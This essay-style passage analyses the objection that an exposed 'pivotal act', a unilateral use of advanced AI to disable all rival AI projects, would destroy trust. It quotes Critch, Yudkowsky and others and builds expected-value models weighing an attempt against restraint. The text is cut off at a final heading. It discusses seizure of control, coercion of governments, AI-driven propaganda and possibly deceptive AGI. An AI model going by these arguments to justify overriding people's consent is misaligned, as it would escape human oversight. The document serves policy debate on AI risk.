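# Replies to the claim that an exposed pivotal-act attempt would cost too much trust

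## Pivotal acts and the objection from lost trust

A pivotal act is one large action, by one actor, that is enough to move the world off a path to AI catastrophe. The idea comes from people who think that a sufficiently advanced AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone, and that somebody will eventually build one unless stopped. In the usual picture, a laboratory reaches advanced AI before anyone else, makes it safe, and uses it to prevent every other project from building an unsafe one. One objection critics raise is that if outsiders learned of such an attempt, they might stop trusting AI developers and safety researchers in general, and the cooperation that could have prevented the disaster would be lost.

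The term "pivotal act" is stricter than it sounds. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, an essay on how people misuse the term, quotes the original definition: actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Setting rival projects back by a year does not qualify if the world then carries on as before. An actor could therefore take drastic action publicly without performing a pivotal act.

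### Why "burn all GPUs"

The best-known argument that a pivotal act is necessary comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky argues that GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, are everywhere, and that knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He reckons that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. A pact among the strongest actors would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI would not stop the next group from building a dangerous one. He concludes that while few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something big enough to stop the others.

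When people ask what that something would be, Yudkowsky's usual answer is "burn all GPUs". He does not propose doing it, because it would require machines that work unsupervised in a complicated open environment, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required and uses it to test proposals, because an AI too weak to do it is probably too weak to stop anyone. He also wanted an example that he could truthfully deny advocating, since every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss.

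The denial covers the method but not the scale. An outsider who asks what Yudkowsky would really want learns only that it is roughly as drastic and just as politically unwelcome. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, Yudkowsky wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

His institute has since turned to the cooperative route, which seeks safety through law, treaty, shared monitoring or agreement among developers. MIRI (2024) described a 2023 change of strategy toward an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an op-ed urging the US government to lead a global halt. The organization most closely associated with pivotal acts now needs governments to believe it, so it would have a lot to lose if another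 safety-minded group were caught attempting one.

### Critch's objection

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, posted in April 2022, two months before the post on processes, is the fullest early statement of the case against pivotal acts. It asks the reader to imagine an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. "Force" includes violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. Critch mainly argues that the harm starts when the institution adopts the plan, perhaps years before it could carry it out, because it has to hire people who can live with the plan.

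Such people will treat neighbouring institutions as adversaries, and those institutions will stop wanting to work with them. Suspicion then spreads within the team. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, people leave for other institutions, and a newcomer who voices an ordinary outside opinion starts to look like a possible defector. If the team one day holds a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch expects that, under this pressure, they would do rash things that raise the risk they set out to lower.

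If one company means to settle the future of AI by force, rival laboratories face a contest with a single winner, and they will cut corners to win it. They will also be afraid, even for their physical safety, since an incursion against their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects them to learn of the plan through staff turnover, among other channels. In the second post he adds that a chief executive would also have reason to fear employees who are willing to violate another company's boundaries for the greater good, because they might one day do the same to their own company.

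An undated post with a small mathematical model, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, makes the worry about racing more precise. Two equally capable laboratories each choose whether to accelerate. Accelerating leads to catastrophe with probability *p*, which is worth −1 to both. The status quo is worth 0, building the first friendly AI is worth *u₁*, and seeing the rival build it is worth some smaller amount *u₂*. In one version, whoever builds friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development, which is what a pivotal act would achieve, and so the world runs the risk *p* only once, however many laboratories race. In the other version nobody gets that control, and two racing laboratories run the risk twice. With *p* = 0.6, *u₁* = 1 and *u₂* = 0.5, and an even chance of winning when both race, each laboratory's expected payoffs are:

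| A laboratory's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.40 |
| Race, with a pivotal act in prospect | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Race, with no pivotal act in prospect | −0.20 | −0.72 |

If no pivotal act is in prospect, a laboratory does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. A credible pivotal act changes the right-hand column. If a laboratory expects its rival to race, it now does better by racing too (−0.30 against −0.40), because a second racer adds no danger and might win. It will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

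The model's author admits to not having checked the results carefully, but the payoffs are easy to verify by hand. The results depend on the numbers chosen, and with *p* at 0.05, both laboratories race in either version. The model also assumes that the pivotal act works. If it does, and both laboratories are racing, the chance of catastrophe is 60% instead of 84%. So the model supports Critch's view of how plans affect rivals, but it doesn't show that the plans are bad on balance.

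Critch also attacks the reasoning that leads people to such plans. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first safe project must therefore stop the rest by itself. He argues that well before AGI, a company will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, replying to him, doubted that they would help. The objection from lost trust depends heavily on Critch's prediction about outsiders, because exposure would do much damage only if they would otherwise have helped.

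All of this is prediction, since Critch had no actual attempt to cite. He says that no successful laboratory espoused the idea in 2022, and his direct evidence is that he had met at least a dozen people who argued for it in earnest. His claims about hiring, suspicion and fear are plausible as a description of how organizations behave. He writes mostly about the institution that holds the plan, but a reader of his second post widened the claim, commenting that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, others become less likely to trust or cooperate with the whole community. On that view, people who had no part in the plan and may have opposed it would also be trusted less.

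### Pivotal processes

Critch still thinks humanity should pursue a large change of course, but he proposes that many institutions bring it about, separately or by agreement. He calls this a pivotal process. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is a worldwide defence system that would shut down computers running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He thinks the process is safer because it happens piecemeal, and easier because nobody alarms others by trying to change the world alone, though he does not predict that it will succeed. Yudkowsky answered that the example sounds mild only because it is vague, and asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. Similar proposals now come from the AI industry.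 According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

### What outsiders might discover

Discovering a plan is different from discovering an attempt. A plan can leak through a former employee, a document, or conversation. Critch complains of people at community events who joke about melting chip factories in a way that leaves listeners unsure whether they mean it. At the planning stage, the actor has not yet carried out the act and can still renounce the idea. Most of the harms on Critch's list arise at this stage, because they follow from the intention alone.

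After a failed or partial attempt, others know what the actor intended, and the rivals and governments that the attempt was supposed to forestall can still retaliate. The danger from other AI projects also remains, so the world still needs the cooperative route, which the attempt has made harder. The actor could not expect to fail quietly and try again. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin*, while making a different point about training, that you do not get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. The trust cost, meaning the fall in the chance of a good outcome that comes from others trusting safety-minded actors less, is probably highest in this case.

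A successful act would be difficult to hide, since by definition it changes what everyone else can do with AI. Any loss of trust would then come with an enormous benefit, and preventing catastrophe would depend less on further cooperation. But the actor would have to live among governments and peoples who never consented, and an act that requires upkeep, such as continued monitoring of computing hardware, would need either their acceptance or lasting coercion.

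### Whose trust is at stake

Members of the public who think a warning about AI is a cover for something else will not press politicians to act on it. This suspicion can arise without a scandal. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors on safety for several weeks. OpenAI had announced this cooperation itself, but Yildirim reported that the companies' concern about antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, was making many people deeply suspicious of their motives.

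Governments can withhold laws, treaties and permission. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety between laboratories, as Yildirim also reported. A treaty would require more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that every party will want assurance that the others are not running secret AI projects. A country whose leading laboratory had just tried to disable everyone else's would struggle to give that assurance. Governments can also take control away from a laboratory. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill discussed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models on request or in a crisis. This is closer to Critch's own preference that humanity, not AI companies, should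 hold emergency shutdown powers.

Rival laboratories can refuse to share information about their systems and, more importantly, to restrain themselves. Under the limits that Altman and Brockman want, a company that stopped while the others went on would lose its lead, so each has to believe that the rest will stop too. A laboratory that had tried to shut the others down would struggle to convince them that it would keep its promises.

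An actor's own staff can quickly stop working or go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported the public departure of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Calcalist quoted Coxon as saying of Anthropic's people that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He was describing the race to build AI, and nothing in his remarks suggests a plan for a pivotal act, but the attitude resembles the one that Critch criticized in 2022, and an insider publicly disclosed it. Staff can also act together. More than 1,200 workers at four leading companies asked Washington for help with a plan to slow AI down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Outside evaluators, who test models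 for dangerous abilities, also see some of the work from inside. They can refuse to vouch for a developer, which would give governments and rivals one less reason to trust it.

### The case and the replies to it

The strongest version of the trust objection is that nobody can be confident a pivotal act would work, and a failed one would leave the world dependent on cooperation that the attempt had just damaged. Outsiders cannot easily tell one safety-minded actor from another, so all of them would lose credibility, including those who had argued against the attempt. Cooperation would require governments and rivals to accept burdensome limits based on warnings and promises they can only partly check, and an actor that has lost its credibility cannot quickly regain it.

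Defenders of pivotal acts can answer in five ways:

- Success would earn legitimacy afterwards, because people who understood that the act had saved them would come to accept it.
- Trust in AI developers is already so low that exposure would have little left to destroy.
- Trust counts for little once a crisis has begun, because governments and companies will then follow their immediate interests.
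- Cooperation would fail anyway, so losing the trust it depends on would cost almost nothing.
- A willingness to act only in an emergency costs little, because the actor can cooperate normally the rest of the time.

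## Comparing an attempt with restraint

Critch's list of harms does not settle whether a pivotal act is a bad idea, because the alternative might be worse. John Wentworth made this complaint in the comments under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He granted that planning a unilateral act causes problems, but he thought Critch had listed the problems with one route without comparing it to the alternative. He wanted to know whether aiming for a unilateral act would reduce the chance of human extinction much more than pursuing the same result through the world's governments. Anyone who admits that regulating AI is hard, yet still opposes a unilateral act, has to argue either that the act would be so bad that avoiding it is worth a much higher chance of extinction, or that aiming for it would not lower that chance by much more than a multilateral effort would. Wentworth expected most opponents to believe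 the second claim, and he found no argument for it in Critch's post.

Critch replied that Wentworth was considering the act in isolation and ignoring the harm done on the way to it. Wentworth still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying out a pivotal act "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others react, and that this increase far outweighs every other consideration.

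Another commenter thought the harms on Critch's list were real to some degree, but had not seen anyone weigh the arguments against each other. Critch came closest two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, writing that the side effects alone "might outweigh the benefit of the act" or prevent it from happening. He did not estimate the size of these effects or of the advantages he claimed for a pivotal process.

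### When an attempt beats restraint

Some simple probability is enough to set the comparison out. Suppose an actor must choose between attempting a pivotal act and restraint, meaning that it makes no attempt and relies on the cooperative route. An attempt can end in four ways:

- it succeeds, with probability *s*;
- it fails and outsiders find out, with probability *f*;
- it fails and nobody notices, with probability *u*;
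- it causes a catastrophe itself, with probability *c*.

These four probabilities sum to 1. Now let *v* be the chance of a lasting good outcome after a success, *q₀* the chance under restraint, and *q₁* the chance after an exposed failure. If nobody notices a failure, the world carries on as it would have under restraint, so the chance is still *q₀*. After a catastrophe it is zero. An attempt therefore gives an overall chance of

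*sv* + *fq₁* + *uq₀*

while restraint gives *q₀*. Because the four probabilities sum to 1, *q₀* is the same as *sq₀* + *fq₀* + *uq₀* + *cq₀*. Subtracting this from the chance with an attempt cancels *uq₀* and leaves *s*(*v* − *q₀*) − *f*(*q₀* − *q₁*) − *cq₀*. An attempt beats restraint only if this is positive, which means that

***s*(*v* − *q₀*) > *f*(*q₀* − *q₁*) + *cq₀***

The left-hand side is the gain from success, which is the chance of succeeding multiplied by how much better the world's prospects would be after success than under restraint. If the world would probably have done well under restraint, even a perfect success gains little. If *v* is lower than *q₀*, success leaves the world with worse prospects than restraint would.

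The term *f*(*q₀* − *q₁*) is the expected harm from trust lost through a failed attempt, calculated as the chance of an exposed failure times the resulting fall in the world's prospects. Attributing the whole fall to lost trust is a simplification, since a government might also retaliate, or a rival might speed up out of fear. An attempt that succeeds will also reduce trust, but that loss is included in *v*.

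The term *cq₀* stands for the good futures that the attempt destroys by going catastrophically wrong. It is small if the world was almost certainly doomed without the attempt and large if the world had a decent chance.

Under the inequality, an attempt can be worth making even if it is less likely to succeed than cooperation, because a failed attempt can leave the cooperative route open. Supporters therefore don't have to rest their case on which is likelier to work, as a commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* did in suggesting that most of them would agree that a pivotal act will probably fail but rate regulation's chances lower still. Suppose that failure did no damage, so that *c* was zero and *q₁* equalled *q₀*. Then an attempt with a 1% chance of success would be worth making even if cooperation had a 50% chance, provided that success improved on those odds. A low chance of success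 is therefore not enough to make an attempt a bad bet, and critics are right to concentrate on the consequences of failure. To answer them, supporters have to argue that cooperation is so unlikely to work that damaging it hardly matters.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures below are only illustrative. They describe an attempt that will probably fail in public, in a world where cooperation is more likely to fail than succeed but is not hopeless.

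| How the attempt ends | Probability | Chance of a lasting good outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | *s* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Exposed failure | *f* = 0.5 | *q₁* = 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Unseen failure | *u* = 0.2 | *q₀* = 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Catastrophe | *c* = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All attempts | 1 | | 0.17 |

Restraint gives a 0.30 chance of a good outcome, and the attempt lowers that chance by 0.13. In the inequality, the gain from success is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The losses are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from reduced trust and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from catastrophe, for a total of 0.16. Reduced trust accounts for more than half of that total, but the loss from catastrophe alone is twice the gain.

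The attempt breaks even with restraint when the chance of success, *s*, reaches about 0.37, assuming the probabilities of the other three outcomes stay in the same proportion to one another as *s* rises. Below that threshold, the actor should not try.

The gain depends on the absolute size of *s*, so Wentworth's "multiple orders of magnitude" is not enough to calculate it. Raising the chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but the gain is still less than 0.001. His claim has a stronger implication for cooperation. If a unilateral attempt has a 10% chance of success and is at least a hundred times more likely to work than a multilateral one, the multilateral one has at most a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that no good future is possible without a pivotal act or something equivalent to it. Then *q₀* is at most 0.001. Even if exposure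 reduced *q₀* to zero, the trust cost would be 0.0005 and the catastrophe cost 0.0002, while the gain from success would be almost 0.06. On those premises, Wentworth is right that the gain far outweighs everything else.

But the argument depends heavily on the premise that a good future requires a pivotal act or its equivalent. AI might be easier to make safe than Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect. Or a safe project ahead of its rivals might protect people without shutting the rivals down. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* proposed that such a project could develop defences such as vaccines, deter attacks by threatening to disable any AI that tried to harm many people, and help others to reach compromises. The commenter admitted that a cautious project might lose its lead, because safety takes time and money. Still, every good future reached without a pivotal act or its equivalent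 adds to *q₀*, and Wentworth's ratio does not limit that contribution, because it compares two ways of carrying out a pivotal act.

### How much the answer depends on the outlook under restraint

Published estimates of the danger vary enough to change the result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. None of these is an estimate of *q₀*, because nobody asked the respondents to assume restraint, and avoiding catastrophe isn't quite the same as reaching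 a lasting good outcome.

As a rough guide, however, a 20% chance of catastrophe suggests a *q₀* of about 0.8. An attempt can then be worthwhile only if *v* exceeds 0.8, well above the example's 0.6. Even with *v* at 0.95 and the other probabilities unchanged, the gain from success would be 0.015 and the loss from catastrophe would be 0.16. People who share Bengio's 2023 estimate can therefore reject pivotal acts without mentioning trust. People who think humanity is almost certainly doomed under restraint can also largely ignore trust, because they see little that an exposed attempt could make worse. The trust objection matters most to people whose estimates fall between these two.

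The size of the fall from *q₀* to *q₁* is even less certain. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a plan with strong international cooperation and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. If an exposed attempt moved the world from the first condition to the second, the chance of avoiding takeover would fall by 68 percentage points. That is a generous upper bound on the harm from lost trust, because restraint does not guarantee strong cooperation and a scandal would not end all work on safety. The example assumes a fall of 20 points.

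The people who argued over Critch's posts also disagreed about what kind of choice this is. One critic of pivotal acts said that anyone who thinks doom very likely may favour acts that increase variance, which widen the range of outcomes in the hope of a good one. A defender rejected that description, comparing a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock and saying that most of humanity's hope depends on somebody using it. Each gave the other's preferred route about a 2–5% chance of being how humanity is saved. These figures concern which route would deserve the credit in a good future, so they can't be used as estimates of *s* or *q₀*. Judging by them, though, two people could accept the inequality, do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

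### What each reply would change

Most replies to the trust objection amount to claiming that one of the quantities in the example is wrong. If success earns legitimacy, meaning that those affected come to accept that the actor had the right to act, a good outcome is more likely to last and *v* rises. If trust is already very low, or matters little once a crisis has begun, exposure does little further harm and *q₁* rises to *q₀*. If cooperation would fail anyway, *q₀* falls. For each reply, the table changes the disputed quantity as far as the reply could reasonably justify and keeps the rest of the example the same.

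| Reply | Change | Gain from success | Trust cost | Catastrophe cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Success earns legitimacy | *v* rises to 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Trust is already low, or counts for little in a crisis | *q₁* rises to 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Cooperation would fail anyway | *q₀* falls to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | +0.03 |

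Even with *v* raised to 1, the attempt still does worse than restraint, because *v* matters only in the one case in ten where the act works. Legitimacy couldn't raise *v* that far anyway, since a good outcome might fail to last for other reasons.

Low trust helps the defender more because it removes the loss of trust from the comparison entirely, but the attempt is still worse than restraint by 0.03. Without that loss, an attempt is better than restraint only if *s*(*v* − *q₀*) > *cq₀*. In the example, *v* − *q₀* and *q₀* are both 0.3, so success would have to be more likely than a catastrophe caused by the actor, and it is less likely. Showing that exposure would lose no trust is therefore not enough to show that an attempt is worthwhile.

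Neither side in the original debate thinks the danger of a self-inflicted catastrophe is negligible. Critch warned in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that an AGI carrying out such a large intervention might be deceptive, or misaligned in ways its makers do not understand. Yudkowsky, whom Critch quotes with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, holds that nothing able to prevent every other AGI is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Anyone who attempts a pivotal act with AI must rely on a system strong enough to do terrible damage if its aims are wrong. A value of 0.2 for *c* is a guess, but a defender who wants to put it near zero needs an argument that the system is safe, and none of the replies about trust includes one.

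The claim that cooperation would fail is the only one in the table that reverses the result, because it shrinks both costs and slightly increases the gain. With *q₁* fixed at 0.1, the attempt breaks even when *q₀* is about 0.14, so the attempt can be better than restraint even if cooperation has some chance of success. Wentworth doubts cooperation mainly because the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

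A defender who says that trust is already low should also say whether *q₀* and *q₁* are both high or both low. If the world's prospects stay at 0.3 even after exposure, restraint is better than the attempt. If distrust has already lowered them to 0.1, the attempt is better, but the defender is then in effect arguing that cooperation would fail.

The table leaves out the remaining reply, that being willing to make an attempt only in an emergency does little harm. This reply concerns harm that begins before any attempt, Critch's main worry. The inequality counts only effects from the moment of choice onward, so this earlier harm would have to be included as an extra loss on the right-hand side.

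### What the model leaves out

The inequality divides futures into good ones and the rest, but a pivotal act might lead to something in between, such as survival under a permanent and unwelcome authority. The algebra still works if *v*, *q₀* and *q₁* stand for average values instead of chances, on a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for the best future. People who agree on every prediction might then disagree about *v* because they differ in how much they mind living under coercion. The inequality does not account for the view that the act is wrong whatever its consequences.

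An attempt could also partly succeed by delaying rival projects without stopping them. This would count here as an exposed failure, but the delay might give governments time to prepare. If that time were worth more than the lost trust, *q₁* would be higher than *q₀*, and the exposed failure would be a net gain. The delay could also be wasted if rivals rebuilt in secret and everyone stopped talking to one another.

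The model allows only one attempt, but an actor whose failure goes unnoticed could try again. If the odds stayed the same and the actor kept trying until it succeeded or its failure was noticed, the example's overall loss would grow from 0.13 to about 0.16. Retrying multiplies the gain and the losses by the same factor, so it increases the size of the overall gain or loss without changing which one it is.

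After an exposed failure, the world's prospects are 0.1, and anyone considering another attempt has to compare it with that figure. If there is no more trust to lose and the other odds are unchanged, the gain from another success would be 0.05 and the loss from catastrophe only 0.02. Another attempt would then be worth making, although the original one was not. In practice, rivals and governments would be on guard, which should lower *s*. But they would also have reason to expect another attempt, which would make cooperation even harder. A careful estimate of *q₁* should take this into account.

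Several actors may face the same choice at once. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an attempt was worthwhile, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did. Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. As the number of well-meaning actors who can act alone grows, so does the chance that one of them does harm. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the formal result depends on the actors being irrational. A rational actor who noticed that equally well-informed peers were holding back would infer that its own estimate was too high. This would reduce the risk, but a secretive project may not know what its peers have concluded, and Critch expects such a project's staff to distrust outside opinion anyway.

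The model also includes rivals only through their effect on the probabilities, but real rivals make their own choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models such choices in a related problem. Two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and the paper works out how bad a loss of control must be for each state to pause, depending on whether the other pauses or keeps racing. A similar model of pivotal acts would have to let rivals respond to the mere possibility of an attempt.

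Finally, an actor has more than two options. It could wait and test its AI further, which might reduce *c*, at the risk that somebody else finishes a dangerous system in the meantime. It could also combine the two routes. One commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that a project with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa, and that any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked the suggestion and said he had considered writing about the best available compromises between doing good unilaterally and respecting other people's consent. A laboratory that developed a way to stop dangerous projects and then asked governments to decide whether to use it would fall between an attempt and restraint. It might give up some speed and secrecy, and so reduce *s*, but lose less trust if things went wrong.

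## Whether success would earn legitimacy afterwards

A company that shut down every other AI project without asking anyone would start with no legitimacy. Some defenders of pivotal acts expect people to accept the act later, once they understand the harm it prevented, which would make the loss of trust temporary.

### The act as its own proof

A commenter under Critch's April 2022 post found something "elegantly self-validating" about a pivotal act that worked. The commenter imagined a team wiping out the world's computing power with some almost magical technology. People might be angry at first, the commenter thought, but they would also be amazed, and the team would have proved that AI research is incredibly dangerous.

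A successful pivotal act would remove one reason outsiders find warnings about AI hard to believe, which is that the warnings concern machines nobody has built yet. A laboratory that had just overpowered every other AI project in the world would no longer have to argue that such machines are possible.

It is less clear what else the act would prove, since an outsider could infer either that somebody had to stop the other projects or that somebody must now stop this one. The only AI known to have attacked the whole world would be the actor's own, and it would have done what its makers wanted. That is awkward for people who argue that advanced AI is extremely hard to control. Rival laboratories could say that control is evidently possible and that the real danger is a company with too much power. An outsider would see the act as justified only if they already believed that the other projects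 would have lost control of their systems, and the act provides no evidence of that.

The commenter did not recommend the strategy to laboratories either. In the same comment, they wrote that it was almost impossible to imagine a medium-sized or even a fairly large team succeeding without starting a nuclear war or accidentally destroying the world. They agreed with Critch that the loss of trust would be large, and saw a possible use for pivotal acts only if a powerful government was on board or the team had become the next Amazon.

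Another commenter compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. The commenter thought releasing it would obviously be right if it worked as advertised, because official approval and distribution would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. The comparison helps explain why later acceptance can seem natural, since people would notice that they had stopped falling ill. A pivotal act that kept AI from killing them would give them no comparable experience.

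### Handing the decision back

Nate Soares of MIRI has often heard the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. He answers it in an essay urging AI developers not to leave their fingerprints on the future, and his answer doesn't rely on gratitude. He would prefer a healthy worldwide collaboration, but he thinks none exists, so he concludes that the job falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. He says that group should first stabilise the situation so that nobody is about to destroy the world with AGI, then pass the question of what to do with the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He warns against making anybody's present morals permanent, whether a company's, a nation's or humanity's as a whole, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so with theirs.

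On this account, the actor would earn acceptance by giving power away. Soares is fairly optimistic about that stage. With no danger of imminent destruction, humanity could take as long as it liked to weigh its options. He says alignment researchers have made progress on how to hand over the decision, and the serious ones he knows are all trying to avoid imposing their own preferences. He also thinks any group that got that far would have shown unusual competence and sanity, which he expects to go together with being willing to give up control.

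These reasons might reassure somebody who knows the researchers. A foreign government could not easily check the reasons, and it would have just seen the researchers carry out a secret plan. The researchers could make their promise more believable by publishing the terms of the handover in advance, but that would reveal the plan.

Good intentions also don't settle what happens if the new process decides to let AI development resume. If the process has the power to do this, it may undo the pivotal act. If the actor has withheld that power, it has kept for itself the decision that other people care about most. Soares could answer that a well-informed process with plenty of time would probably choose sensibly. But someone would have to design that process, and he has little faith in committees or in a binding vote of all humanity, so the actor would presumably design it at first. People who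 objected to the actor seizing control would have much the same reason to object to it choosing how they are governed.

### Attempts that fail in public

Legitimacy earned through success does not help an actor that fails. In the earlier worked example, one attempt in ten succeeds and five in ten fail in public. An actor caught halfway cannot justify the attempt by pointing to a rescue or handing over a stable world.

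A defender might try to extend the self-validation argument by saying that even a failed attempt could reveal an AI so powerful that frightened governments would agree to restrain everybody. That would raise *q₁*, the world's chance of a good outcome after an exposed failure. The idea is not absurd, because governments often regulate after a scare. But they would be reacting to a threat from a safety-minded actor, and would be unlikely to let that actor or its allies help write the rules. They might also decide that they needed such an AI themselves. And if the attempt failed because the AI was too weak, it would be a much less convincing demonstration.

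### A disaster that nobody sees

After a successful act, businesses, hospitals and universities that relied on the disabled systems would immediately see what they had lost. The benefit would be a catastrophe that did not happen, and nobody could verify that it would have happened without the act. Even people who took the danger seriously might not feel rescued. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, as Yoshua Bengio did in 2023, would think there was an 80% chance that the act had prevented nothing.

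In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied how people judge a risky decision once they know how it turned out. They gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation kills 8% of patients but would otherwise relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life. Some versions of a case differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result should have made no difference to their ratings.

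Success raised ratings by 0.70 on average across all seven matched pairs. For the heart operation, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. In the rest they rated both the same, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

That problem probably made the effect look smaller than it was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings of the decisions differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

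Defenders of pivotal acts can take some encouragement from this. If an actor took a reckless gamble and won, people might think better of its judgement than it deserved. Baron and Hershey also found that a good outcome made people more willing to let the decision-maker choose for them, which is closer to legitimacy than a high rating of the decision-maker's reasoning.

But the people in these experiments knew whether the patient had lived. After a pivotal act, people would disagree about whether there had been a danger to prevent. Baron and Hershey also found that people judging monetary gambles thought better of a choice if they learned that the rejected option had turned out badly. A successful pivotal act would prevent people from learning this, because nobody would find out what the other AI projects would have done. Outcome bias also works against an actor that fails, because people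 would probably judge an exposed failure more harshly than the original decision deserved. In the worked example, failure is the more likely result.

### Surviving the aftermath

The actor may not have enough time to win acceptance. In an online exchange about melting the world's GPUs, a questioner asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or coalition of governments to back the team responsible. Without such backing, the questioner expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate its AI and force the team to use the AI for other purposes.

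Yudkowsky repeated that the example was unrealistic. He also argued that an AI able to carry it out could probably destroy other things, or credibly threaten to. But he could not see how anybody would get into that position in anything like the current world. He doubted that the owners of the big laboratories, or their local governments, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. Even if researchers worked out how to make the AI safe, he said, they would still face a "sociological problem" that looked much less impossible but that he did not know how to solve. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

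The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and its makers, and a small state that had destroyed so much of other people's property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure. Someone else replied that an ally able to find and destroy things anywhere would make Singapore a less attractive target. The questioner also feared that researchers might solve the technical problem by some miracle and then fail anyway because nobody had worked on the political one.

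A commenter under Critch's post was more pessimistic, arguing that every government would regard the team as an enemy and that countries would rebuild their chip factories and race harder than before. To prevent that, the team would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies. The team would then have to govern, or else take over or win over the existing governments. The commenter didn't think this was obviously easier than convincing governments in the first place. Another participant replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments, and mentioned AI-driven propaganda as one conceivable way to avoid it, though not as a realistic proposal.

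If a police force or an army can stop the actor, governments may undo the act before anyone appreciates it. If nobody can stop the actor, people have little choice but to go along, and their acceptance will be hard to distinguish from submission. Propaganda might produce sincere approval, but only until people discovered where that approval came from. The reply therefore works only if the actor is strong enough to survive the first months and restrained enough afterwards that people could safely reject it. A powerful government might be strong enough to survive that period, but a company would probably need the backing of one.

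### Israel's raid on Osirak

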